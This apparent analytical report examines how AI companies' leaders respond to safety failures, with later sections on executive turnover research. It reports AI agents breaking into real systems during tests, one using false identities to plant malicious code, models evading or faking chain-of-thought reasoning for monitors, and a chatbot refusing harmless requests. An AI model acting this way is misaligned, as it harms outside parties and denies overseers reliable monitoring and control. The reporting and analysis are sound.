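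A real employee could hear in a chat channel that a team had rushed a safety review and ask a friend on that team about it. An evaluator under these terms might never learn of the review, and asking about it could alert the managers responsible. Tomek Korbak, another fired researcher, said the arrangement treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

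OpenAI has reasonable grounds for some of the limits. It needs to protect secrets, and nobody has yet agreed on standards for this kind of work. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, made the point about standards to NPR and said the company expected to deepen these relationships. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and describes the access as "deep" because it includes source code, training data and unreleased models.

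The four contracts give outsiders considerably more access than METR had in June, but much less than employees have. By the plain meaning of the September pledge, OpenAI's commitment has weakened. OpenAI linked the contracts to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge and feared that OpenAI was quietly replacing it with the weaker promise. A second phase that gave outsiders access to Slack and let them choose whom to interview would largely resolve that concern.

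### Why readable reasoning is fragile

Evaluators and automated monitors both need to know what a model is doing. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will copy the answer key" in its chain of thought is easier to catch than one that copies the key without comment. Some of the misbehaviour OpenAI disclosed in September was discovered in written reasoning of this kind.

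A more capable design can make this harder, as simple arithmetic shows. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it often solves a longer problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. To multiply 47 by 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the total is 1,692, which lets a monitor follow every step.

Engineers could instead let the model do more of the work internally, or pass its internal state directly from one step to the next. A written token is one choice from perhaps 200,000, so it carries less than 18 bits of information, while an internal state can consist of thousands of numbers. Passing that state forward preserves much more information and may let the model solve harder problems, but the monitor might have only the answer, 1,692, to check.

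Monitorability can also decline without such a redesign. Korbak and Balesni's 2025 paper, whose co-authors included OpenAI researchers, distinguished between a model that needs to reason in writing and one that only tends to. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the paper warned that monitorability "may be fragile" and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so the written record covers less of the work that matters.

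Brockman said that chain-of-thought monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more computation without showing it, according to Business Today. Pachocki had already raised a similar concern in his response to the press report about Astra. In October, OpenAI also agreed with the fired researchers that it should preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

Since then, OpenAI has mainly promised to measure the problem. It says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, but it has not said that a decline would stop a release. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which, according to its system card, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The model may not do this in ordinary work, and OpenAI also monitors actions. Still, OpenAI released it a few weeks after agreeing that monitoring was worth preserving,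 which suggests that this commitment does not yet constrain its releases much.

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November Pachocki published an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that AI companies should agree on limits on their models' capabilities. Companies would cross a limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile," according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

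Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text. A perfect predictor would score 1. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

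OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. The field usually uses the natural logarithm, which turns a perplexity of 4 into about 1.39. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. When OpenAI's models reached about 0.76, they began to produce important results in mathematics. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and the mathematics model about 47%.

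Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%. He also thinks AI systems could help pretraining advance rapidly as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. He bases his case on a few past jumps and acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score. That uncertainty makes a limit hard to choose, but it also supports his argument for stopping before the next jump.

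Most other companies cannot run the same test of the measure, because OpenAI calculated its scores on code from its own internal systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Microsoft could, because OpenAI let it use the data and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For companies that divide text differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring prediction per byte.

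According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also lists as weaknesses that perplexity has no known minimum score and is only weakly connected to any particular task. A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures pretraining and misses what models gain from later training. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Both of OpenAI's 2026 pauses included reinforcement learning, which a limit based on perplexity alone would not restrict. Pachocki proposed using "other measurements" as well, and a limit would probably have to rely heavily on them.

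OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, which show competitors how far its research has got. Several METR employees, including Ajeya Cotra, welcomed the disclosure. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify who would verify the milestone. He proposed a joint commitment, and OpenAI has not said it would stop at 0.70 if its rivals continued.

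## Google and Anthropic: failures without a break at the top

Public failures at Google and Anthropic did not split either company's leaders, so a public failure is not enough on its own to cause a split. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and the company withdrew the image feature. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

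Both leadership groups appear to have stayed together. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, Google DeepMind, introduced the Gemini 3 model together in November 2025, 21 months after the image failure. All seven of Anthropic's founders were still at the company in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists them from the company's revised prospectus: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. But only four months had passed since the disclosure, so Anthropic's case is much less settled than Google's.

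### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks users were posting historically inaccurate images it had made. A request for a German soldier of 1943 might produce a racially mixed group, as might a request for America's founding fathers. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google stopped it from making any images of people.

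Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president whose division included the Gemini app, explained the failure in a blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to look alike. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for a particular historical scene. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

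Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 4% of its market value the following Monday. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Google should remove the people who had let this happen, including Pichai if necessary. Pichai called the chatbot's biased answers "completely unacceptable" in a 27 February memo to staff, which Semafor published. He promised better testing, a stricter launch process and "structural changes," and blamed nobody by name.

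Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, told developers a few days later that the company had "definitely messed up," mostly by not testing thoroughly. Neither he nor Page called for a change of chief executive. Their opinion of Pichai mattered more than Thompson's because together they hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

Hassabis said that month that the feature would be back within a couple of weeks, but Google took six months to restore images of people. It did so at the end of August 2024, with a newer image model and for paying subscribers first.

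### Did the pictures cost Raghavan his job?

On 17 October 2024 Pichai moved Raghavan from running search, advertising and related products to a new post as chief technologist. Nick Fox, one of Raghavan's deputies, took over the division. The Gemini app team moved to Google DeepMind, under Hassabis.

Several facts suggest that Raghavan's change of role was linked to the pictures. He had signed the apology, he lost responsibility for the product that had failed, and Pichai had promised structural changes in February. His new title also came without the large business he had been running, so the company may have been removing him politely.

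But Pichai had been gathering Google's AI work under Hassabis since he merged the company's two main AI laboratories in April 2023, ten months before the pictures. In April 2024 he moved more of the teams that build models into Google DeepMind, along with staff who worked on responsible AI. The October transfer continued that policy. Pichai said he made the change so that the people building the app would get new models faster by working alongside the teams that build them. He also said that Raghavan, after 12 years at Google, had decided to return to his roots in computer science. Companies often say such things about executives they have forced out of a job, so his statement is weak evidence that Raghavan chose to move.

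What happened to the teams involved is a stronger sign that Pichai was not punishing people for the pictures. Hassabis's division had built Imagen 2, the image model behind the faulty feature, and it gained responsibility for the app. Sissie Hsiao, who led the app team, kept her job and moved with it.

Other possible causes also arose during those eight months. In May 2024 Google's search engine began showing AI-written summaries, one of which recommended putting glue on pizza. In August a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Raghavan was running search when both happened. OpenAI's chatbot also remained far better known than Google's all year.

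The image-generation failure came partly from how a product team had tuned a model, so it probably strengthened the case for putting the app and the model under one boss. But it doesn't explain the timing well, and Raghavan would quite likely have moved without it. This was not a split, because he stayed at the company and did not publicly oppose the decision.

### The pledge Anthropic gave up first

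Anthropic weakened its best-known safety commitment before its test breaches, so they cannot have caused the change.

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. The condition did not mention competitors. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would hold back development over a serious risk only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over its rivals. The company also took on other duties, including publishing safety goals and reporting regularly on the risks of its models.

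Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused, the world might become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind only itself while its competitors went ahead.

Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Under the new terms, Anthropic no longer has to stop if the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and Anthropic itself judges how close the race is. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that danger could now build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but the company knew in 2023 that it would have rivals.

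Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 9 February, 15 days before the new policy. Axios (2026) reported that he was leaving partly to write poetry. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* recalled his warning that the world was in peril, though he had several crises in mind besides AI. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to act on their values. He may well have known the policy was coming, since a revision of this size takes months, but he did not give it as his reason for leaving. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's main decisions depended on his consent.

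### Three break-ins and a British test

Anthropic found the break-ins when it reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs, and it reported three incidents on 30 July, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. An outside contractor had set up its test environment wrongly, so models that should have been attacking practice targets could reach the internet. They broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

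A separate case followed five days later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access. Diario TI reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to influence its maintainer. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

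In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, not just the contractor. The models were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and they showed motivated reasoning, which means they read the evidence so as to keep a conclusion they had already reached, for instance that a live server must be part of the exercise. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. That makes its explanation more candid, but it also means that its leaders knew of the tendencies before the tests went wrong.

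### A pause after saying none was needed

Anthropic's public position changed during August. On the 14th, it said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training, and Axios wrote that the two companies had swapped their usual roles.

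On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after all, stopping its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasts this with the earlier statement. The two are compatible, since stopping the riskiest exercises is much less than halting work on a model. But the pause probably covered 14 August, and a reader of the earlier statement would not have guessed that any training had stopped.

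The company had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own. It built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or reaches the internet unexpectedly. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The company asked outside testers to keep models offline by default and to check the set-up before every run. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August, but some training environments stayed shut until staff could review them or improve the classifier.

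This stoppage was narrower than OpenAI's in August. No founder or executive is known to have opposed it or complained that it was too small.

### Coxon leaves, and his colleague agrees with him

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had come from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Reporter.gr, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, describes his resignation as one of the first by an Anthropic employee over the dangers of AI.

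He had found the company's safety work sincere, but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces, in Turkish, his posts comparing his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

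Coxon's account makes it hard to blame Anthropic's breaches for his exit. According to Hindustan Times, METR's report on OpenAI's attack had alarmed him. The breaches may have added to his worries, but his argument was about the race to build AI that improves itself, and it didn't depend on whether Anthropic's test environments were sealed.

In an unusual public reply, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger and his chief executive, Amodei, largely agreed. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its most advanced research. Hubinger quoted it with approval and added that development was becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. It is difficult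 to lead a revolt against a chief executive who concedes the main point, even though conceding it is easier than acting on it.

### METR gets a desk

Amodei also promised embedded evaluators in his essay, and on 15 October Anthropic announced the first of them. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

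METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing inspectors inside the largest banks. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

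Anthropic made the exception for architecture because of the risk of leaks, but a new architecture could also hide more of a model's reasoning. METR might then see that the model's written reasoning had become less informative without learning why.

Even so, Anthropic made a specific promise in September and largely kept it within five weeks. The terms come much closer to an employee's access than those OpenAI signed with its evaluators in November. METR can write about what it finds but, unlike a bank inspector, cannot order changes.

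The breaches probably contributed to this commitment, since Anthropic was already planning in August to have METR review them. But METR had been reviewing the company's risk reports for a year, and OpenAI's attack and the uproar over Coxon's resignation put pressure on every company.

### What two dozen people told Axios

The best evidence of internal disagreement came out on 24 November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep such models inside the company, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Some of the sources said that the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote out a false version to satisfy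 the people monitoring them.

Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that their bosses would put profits first. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose pretraining Anthropic had delayed to allow more time for security.

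IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that all the sources were anonymous, which is understandable because people who discuss unreleased models with a reporter could lose their jobs. But Mills does not say how many of the sources worked at Anthropic, and some of those who described the debate over training were outside both companies. If 20 of the sources were from OpenAI and a handful from Anthropic, the article would be much weaker evidence about Anthropic than its headline suggests. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of either workforce, and they may not be typical, since contented employees seldom contact reporters.

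Mills mostly describes a dispute between employees and executives. She does not report that any founder, director or research head at Anthropic wanted to stop and lost the argument. Without such a report, her article is not evidence of a split among the company's leaders.

Six days later Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he could delay it further if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The timing suggests that the employees had won a concession, but the company may equally have decided on the delay before the article came out, since the spokesperson had already mentioned holding back for security.

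The delay counts against the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic. After going through the company's share prospectus in October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. However, the delay does not restore the 2023 pledge, because Amodei chose to wait and can choose differently next time.

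### Seven founders and one share

Anthropic's founders had already been through one split, when they left OpenAI in 2020. People who give up good jobs at the same time for similar reasons are likely to agree about a lot, and those who disagreed with them stayed at OpenAI. According to faultline theory, this should make a group less likely to split. The founders share a history, a length of service and a belief about the danger of AI, so an argument about safety doesn't automatically divide newcomers from veterans.

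In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and Clark sincerely believe what they say about the risks. Coxon, who had reason to be harsh, said something similar about the company as a whole. The belief he described also gives people a reason to stay after a failure. People who think that someone will build dangerous AI regardless, and that their company is more careful than the others, can see a breach as a reason to work harder on security. As Coxon complained, the same belief can excuse almost anything short of catastrophe.

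The founders' ownership is unusually equal. Financial Express reports that each holds between about 241.4 million and 245.3 million ordinary shares, a difference of less than 2%. None of them is much richer than the rest or has much more to lose from a delay.

Their votes are tied together too. When Anthropic listed its shares, it gave a company owned by the seven founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when most of them cannot agree, the special share follows the public shareholders' vote. A founder who deadlocks the group therefore leaves the decision to the public shareholders, which none of the founders is likely to want.

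Departures end the share only if the number of founders stays below three for 90 days, so four could leave and the other three would still control the vote. The arrangement penalises founders who stay and quarrel, but it does little to stop the losing side from leaving.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove most of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, but the directors they choose presumably could. This formally resembles the power that OpenAI's board used against Altman, and it might fail for the same reason. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also considers the trustees good at general governance but not specialists in AI safety.

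These voting rules explain little about the summer of 2026. The trust has existed since 2023, but Anthropic did not set out the founders' special share until its October prospectus, after the breaches, the pause and Coxon's resignation. By then the founders had stayed together for five years. It seems more likely that they could agree on such a structure because they trusted one another than that the structure kept them together.

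### Money, size and time

Google's leaders had much less in common but stayed together. Pichai is a hired manager, Hassabis is a scientist who sold his start-up to Google, and Raghavan ran the business that made most of Google's money. A leadership group can therefore survive without shared beliefs or a shared history, though both may help.

Concentrated voting control keeps the person at the top in place but does little to keep other leaders from leaving, so it does not explain why some leadership groups stayed together and others split. Brin and Page could have replaced Pichai but left him in place, which protected him from critics such as Thompson. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had at least as much control, yet Yann LeCun and all of Musk's co-founders still left.

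Google's size helped because it had enough divisions to move Raghavan to another senior job, whereas a small start-up might have had to let him go. Meta is also enormous, but LeCun was unwilling to work in the structure it offered him.

Money may matter more than size. Richard Cyert and James March thought that slack, or spare resources, lets a coalition put off its hardest choices, and both companies had a lot of it. Google's advertising business continued as usual while Gemini could not generate pictures of people. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could move 150 engineers to security without leaving its products short of resources. The failures were also fairly easy to fix. Google could switch off one feature and keep the chatbot running, and Anthropic could suspend some tests and keep selling Claude. Cruise's leaders did not have that choice,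 because the company had injured someone and lost its permits.

Anthropic may have avoided a break at the top because too little time has passed since the July disclosure. Suppose each founder had a 10% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all seven would stay for five years is about 2.5%, so their long record together is unlikely to be luck. The chance that all seven would stay for the four months since the disclosure is about 78%, or about 59% if the breaches had doubled each founder's annual chance of leaving. Four months without a departure are therefore nearly as likely after a damaging failure as after a harmless one. Founders' decisions are not really independent, but allowing for that would not make the four months more informative.

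About seven months after the Llama 4 launch, LeCun told colleagues that he was leaving. Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI six months after the board crisis that ended his influence. That much time will not have passed since Anthropic's failure until early 2027, and by then Amodei will have had to decide whether to release the model he has delayed.

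## What studies of other companies show about turnover after failure

Six companies are too few to show how often leaders lose their jobs after a public failure. Researchers have much larger samples for a different kind of failure, the accounting restatement, in which a company admits that its published figures were wrong and corrects them. Restatements have a public date, and there are enough of them for researchers to compare each company with a similar one that did not restate its figures.

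### Departures after a restatement

*The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2006) counted the companies that lost at least one top manager within two years. *A Changing of the Guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) used event history analysis, which estimates how likely people are to leave as time passes. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* tracked directors who were not employees for three years after the company restated its accounts.

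| Study | Companies that restated | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Restatements announced in 1997 or 1998 | Companies of similar age and size in the same industry | About 60% lost a top manager, against 35% |
| Arthaud-Day and colleagues | Companies with a material restatement | A matched sample | Chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave, directors about 70% more likely |
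| *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* | 409 companies, 1997–2001 | Companies with similar performance | Director turnover was 48% where the company had overstated its earnings, against 33% |

All three studies found more departures after a restatement. *A changing of the guard* (2005), a conference version of the second study, also reports that restating companies were more likely to hire their next chief executive from outside and to separate the roles of chief executive and chairman. Boards may have been trying to show outsiders that the company had changed.

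Some of the directors may have left by choice. Pozner (2007), in *An Exploration of the Social Mechanisms Driving the Consequences of Earnings Restatements*, studied large American companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2003. She found that more outside directors left when the board was more independent, which she took as a sign that they had chosen to leave. But an independent board may be better at pushing out members, so the finding is only suggestive.

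### How many would have left anyway

The Desai figures allow a rough estimate. Of every 100 restating companies, about 60 lost a top manager. If those companies would otherwise have lost managers at the same rate as the similar ones, 35 of the 60 would have had a departure anyway. The restatement then accounts for the other 25:

(60 − 35) ÷ 60 ≈ 42%

So at more than half of the companies where someone left, someone would probably have left without the restatement. The same calculation for outside directors gives (48 − 33) ÷ 48, or about 31%. The figures of 60 and 35 are for companies, not people, so at a company that would have lost someone anyway, a restatement may also have changed who left or added a second departure.

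The estimate assumes that, without a restatement, the restating companies would have lost managers as often as the similar companies did. That may be wrong, because a company with bad accounts often has other troubles, such as falling sales or poor management. If 45 of the 100 restating companies would have lost a manager anyway, the restatement explains 15 of the 60, or a quarter.

It also assumes that a restatement never keeps anyone in their job. But a board might ask a finance chief who was about to retire to stay and correct the accounts. If that happened at five companies, only 30 of the 60 would have had a departure anyway, and the share caused by the restatement would rise to half.

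The method works badly for a company that often loses senior people. At OpenAI's 2026 rate, 97% of two-month periods would include a departure by chance, so an accident that guaranteed a departure could raise the figure by only three percentage points. For OpenAI, looking at who left and whether the monthly departure rate changed is more useful.

AI companies also differ in how long their staff stay. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that about 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If each company had ten leaders who left at the same steady rate as its staff, the chance of losing at least one within six months would be about 43% at Anthropic and 63% at OpenAI, even if neither had a failure. A single departure is therefore weaker evidence of trouble at OpenAI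 than at Anthropic.

Leaders may stay longer than their staff because they often hold more shares. The OpenAI figure may also include people who left over the disputes of 2023 and 2024. If so, it is too high to use as a normal rate and would make the effect of a later failure look smaller than it was.

### After a fraud case

Managers rarely keep their jobs after authorities name them in a fraud case. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) traced all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, and employers had explicitly fired most of them. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences averaging 4.3 years.

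Enforcement can take years, so some of the 93% would have left even without a scandal. A manager with a 15% chance of leaving each year has a 56% chance of leaving within five years. But ordinary turnover at that rate could not produce 93%, and it would not explain why most of these people were fired.

The 93% job-loss figure applies only to people whom investigators held responsible, not to all leaders of a company in a scandal. Investigators may also have named some people partly because their employers had already dismissed and blamed them.

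Karpoff and colleagues found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. The finding about shareholders matters for AI because an accident can badly hurt a pedestrian or a hacked company while the developer's investors lose little. If boards react mainly to their investors' losses, fewer leaders should lose their jobs over such an accident than over a similarly serious fraud.

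### Who takes the blame

Warren Boeker's *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992) found that when a company performed poorly, weak chief executives tended to lose their jobs, while powerful ones kept theirs and the managers below them were dismissed instead. A chief executive who owns a lot of the company, or who chose its directors, has a large say in whom the board holds responsible. He can also influence what the directors hear about the failure.

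Founders usually have this kind of power. In *Accounting Irregularities and Executive Turnover in Founder-Managed Firms*, Leone and Liu (2010) compared 96 newly public companies that had disclosed accounting irregularities with similar companies that had not. After an irregularity, 49% of chief executives who had not founded the company lost their jobs, compared with 29% of founders. Finance chiefs were more likely to leave when the chief executive was a founder.

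The magazine CFO reported that about 65% of finance chiefs overall left after an irregularity, and more than 80% of those working under a founder. It also reported that when the founder kept his job, the finance chief left about 60% of the time. These numbers cannot all describe the same companies. If 71% of founders kept their jobs and 60% of their finance chiefs left, those departures would account for about 43% of all finance chiefs under founders. Even if every finance chief whose founder lost his job also left, the total would be only about 72%. The magazine may have mixed figures from different periods or subsamples. The study's abstract confirms that finance chiefs left more often under founders, but the 80% figure is doubtful.

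Leone and Liu also looked for signs that these finance chiefs were scapegoats. According to CFO, those fired from founder-led companies were less likely than those fired elsewhere to face later action from the securities regulator, and more likely to find another job. If they had been more to blame, one would expect the opposite. This is a clever test because the regulator and new employers had no reason to protect the founder, but the result is an average and is weak evidence about any one person.

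Their most striking example is Bradley Harris, finance chief of the property company GMH Community Trust. In 2006 he sent the board a memo about pressure from his boss to take aggressive accounting positions. The audit committee found no wrongdoing. The company then restated its earnings and fired Harris on the same day.

*Power dynamics within top management* (2002), a study of 387 large American corporations, concluded that senior executives often play an important part in removing the chief executive. It focused on cases where an insider took over, and insiders have something to gain from the removal. Mira Murati's role in Sam Altman's dismissal fits this pattern only partly, since she soon worked to bring him back.

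How a company explains success may also affect whom it blames for failure. *Organizational Identity Orientation and CEO Dismissal After Corporate Misconduct* (Fewer, Ma and Farro) found that companies which emphasise personal achievement were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after misconduct. Companies that emphasise interdependence were less likely to, because they tended to see the misconduct as a fault of the whole system. That view can be fair, but it can also benefit the chief executive.

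*Of Scapegoats and Signals* examined how investors reacted when a chief executive left after financial misrepresentation. Investors reacted more favourably when the company either clearly blamed the executive or clearly signalled a change of direction, and less favourably when it did some of each. A board that is unsure who was at fault may therefore have a financial reason to pretend to be sure. The study measured investors' reactions, which do not show whether the company fixed the underlying problem.

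### Do faultlines lead to conflict?

Lau and Murnighan's faultline theory predicts trouble in a group whose members' differences coincide. *Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011), for years the main summary of the evidence, pooled 39 studies covering 4,366 teams and reported that strong faultlines increased conflict and reduced cohesion, satisfaction and performance. Thatcher and Patel later retracted the paper after finding errors that they believed might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*. Its results are no longer usable, although older textbooks and articles may still repeat them.

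The two researchers later published a much larger analysis with new co-authors. *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) combined 168 studies of 24,953 teams. It separated dormant faultlines, which an observer can work out from a list of members' attributes, from activated ones, where members themselves feel they belong to opposing camps.

Dormant faultlines were linked to more conflict but not directly to performance or satisfaction, which suffered when the faultlines became active. In some kinds of team, dormant faultlines were linked to worse performance, but not in top management teams or boards. So a divided leadership may well argue more than a united one and still do its job. Leaders may be better than other people at working with colleagues they disagree with, or their companies' results may depend on too many other things for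 the effect to show.

None of this directly measures whether people resign, but it suggests that a divided group breaks up after an accident only if something makes its members feel the division. A decision about whether to halt a product could do that at a company where the researchers want to stop and the business side wants to continue.

### What threat does to a group

A serious failure may also change how leaders make decisions. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in a similar way. They take in less information, and power moves to fewer people, usually nearer the top. Both changes push them towards what they already know how to do. A manager who normally consults five departments about a fault might consult two, then order the repair that worked last time.

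Consulting fewer people can be sensible when the threat is familiar and time is short. It is dangerous when the problem is new, because the people leaders have stopped consulting may be the ones who understand it. At an AI company, those could be the safety researchers, whose warnings also become more awkward after an accident.

The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. Staw and colleagues based it on a review of earlier work and collected no new data. In some old experiments on small groups, members under stress, including high-ranking ones, instead became more open to information from others. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the later research and concluded that researchers still need to establish which kinds of threat make organisations rigid and under what conditions, and need better methods to do so. After more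 than 40 years, the theory still doesn't predict whether a leaked chat log, a lawsuit and a fatal accident should have the same effect.

### Do AI companies keep their promises?

Commitments have been studied less systematically than departures. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the American government in 2023. The average score was a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

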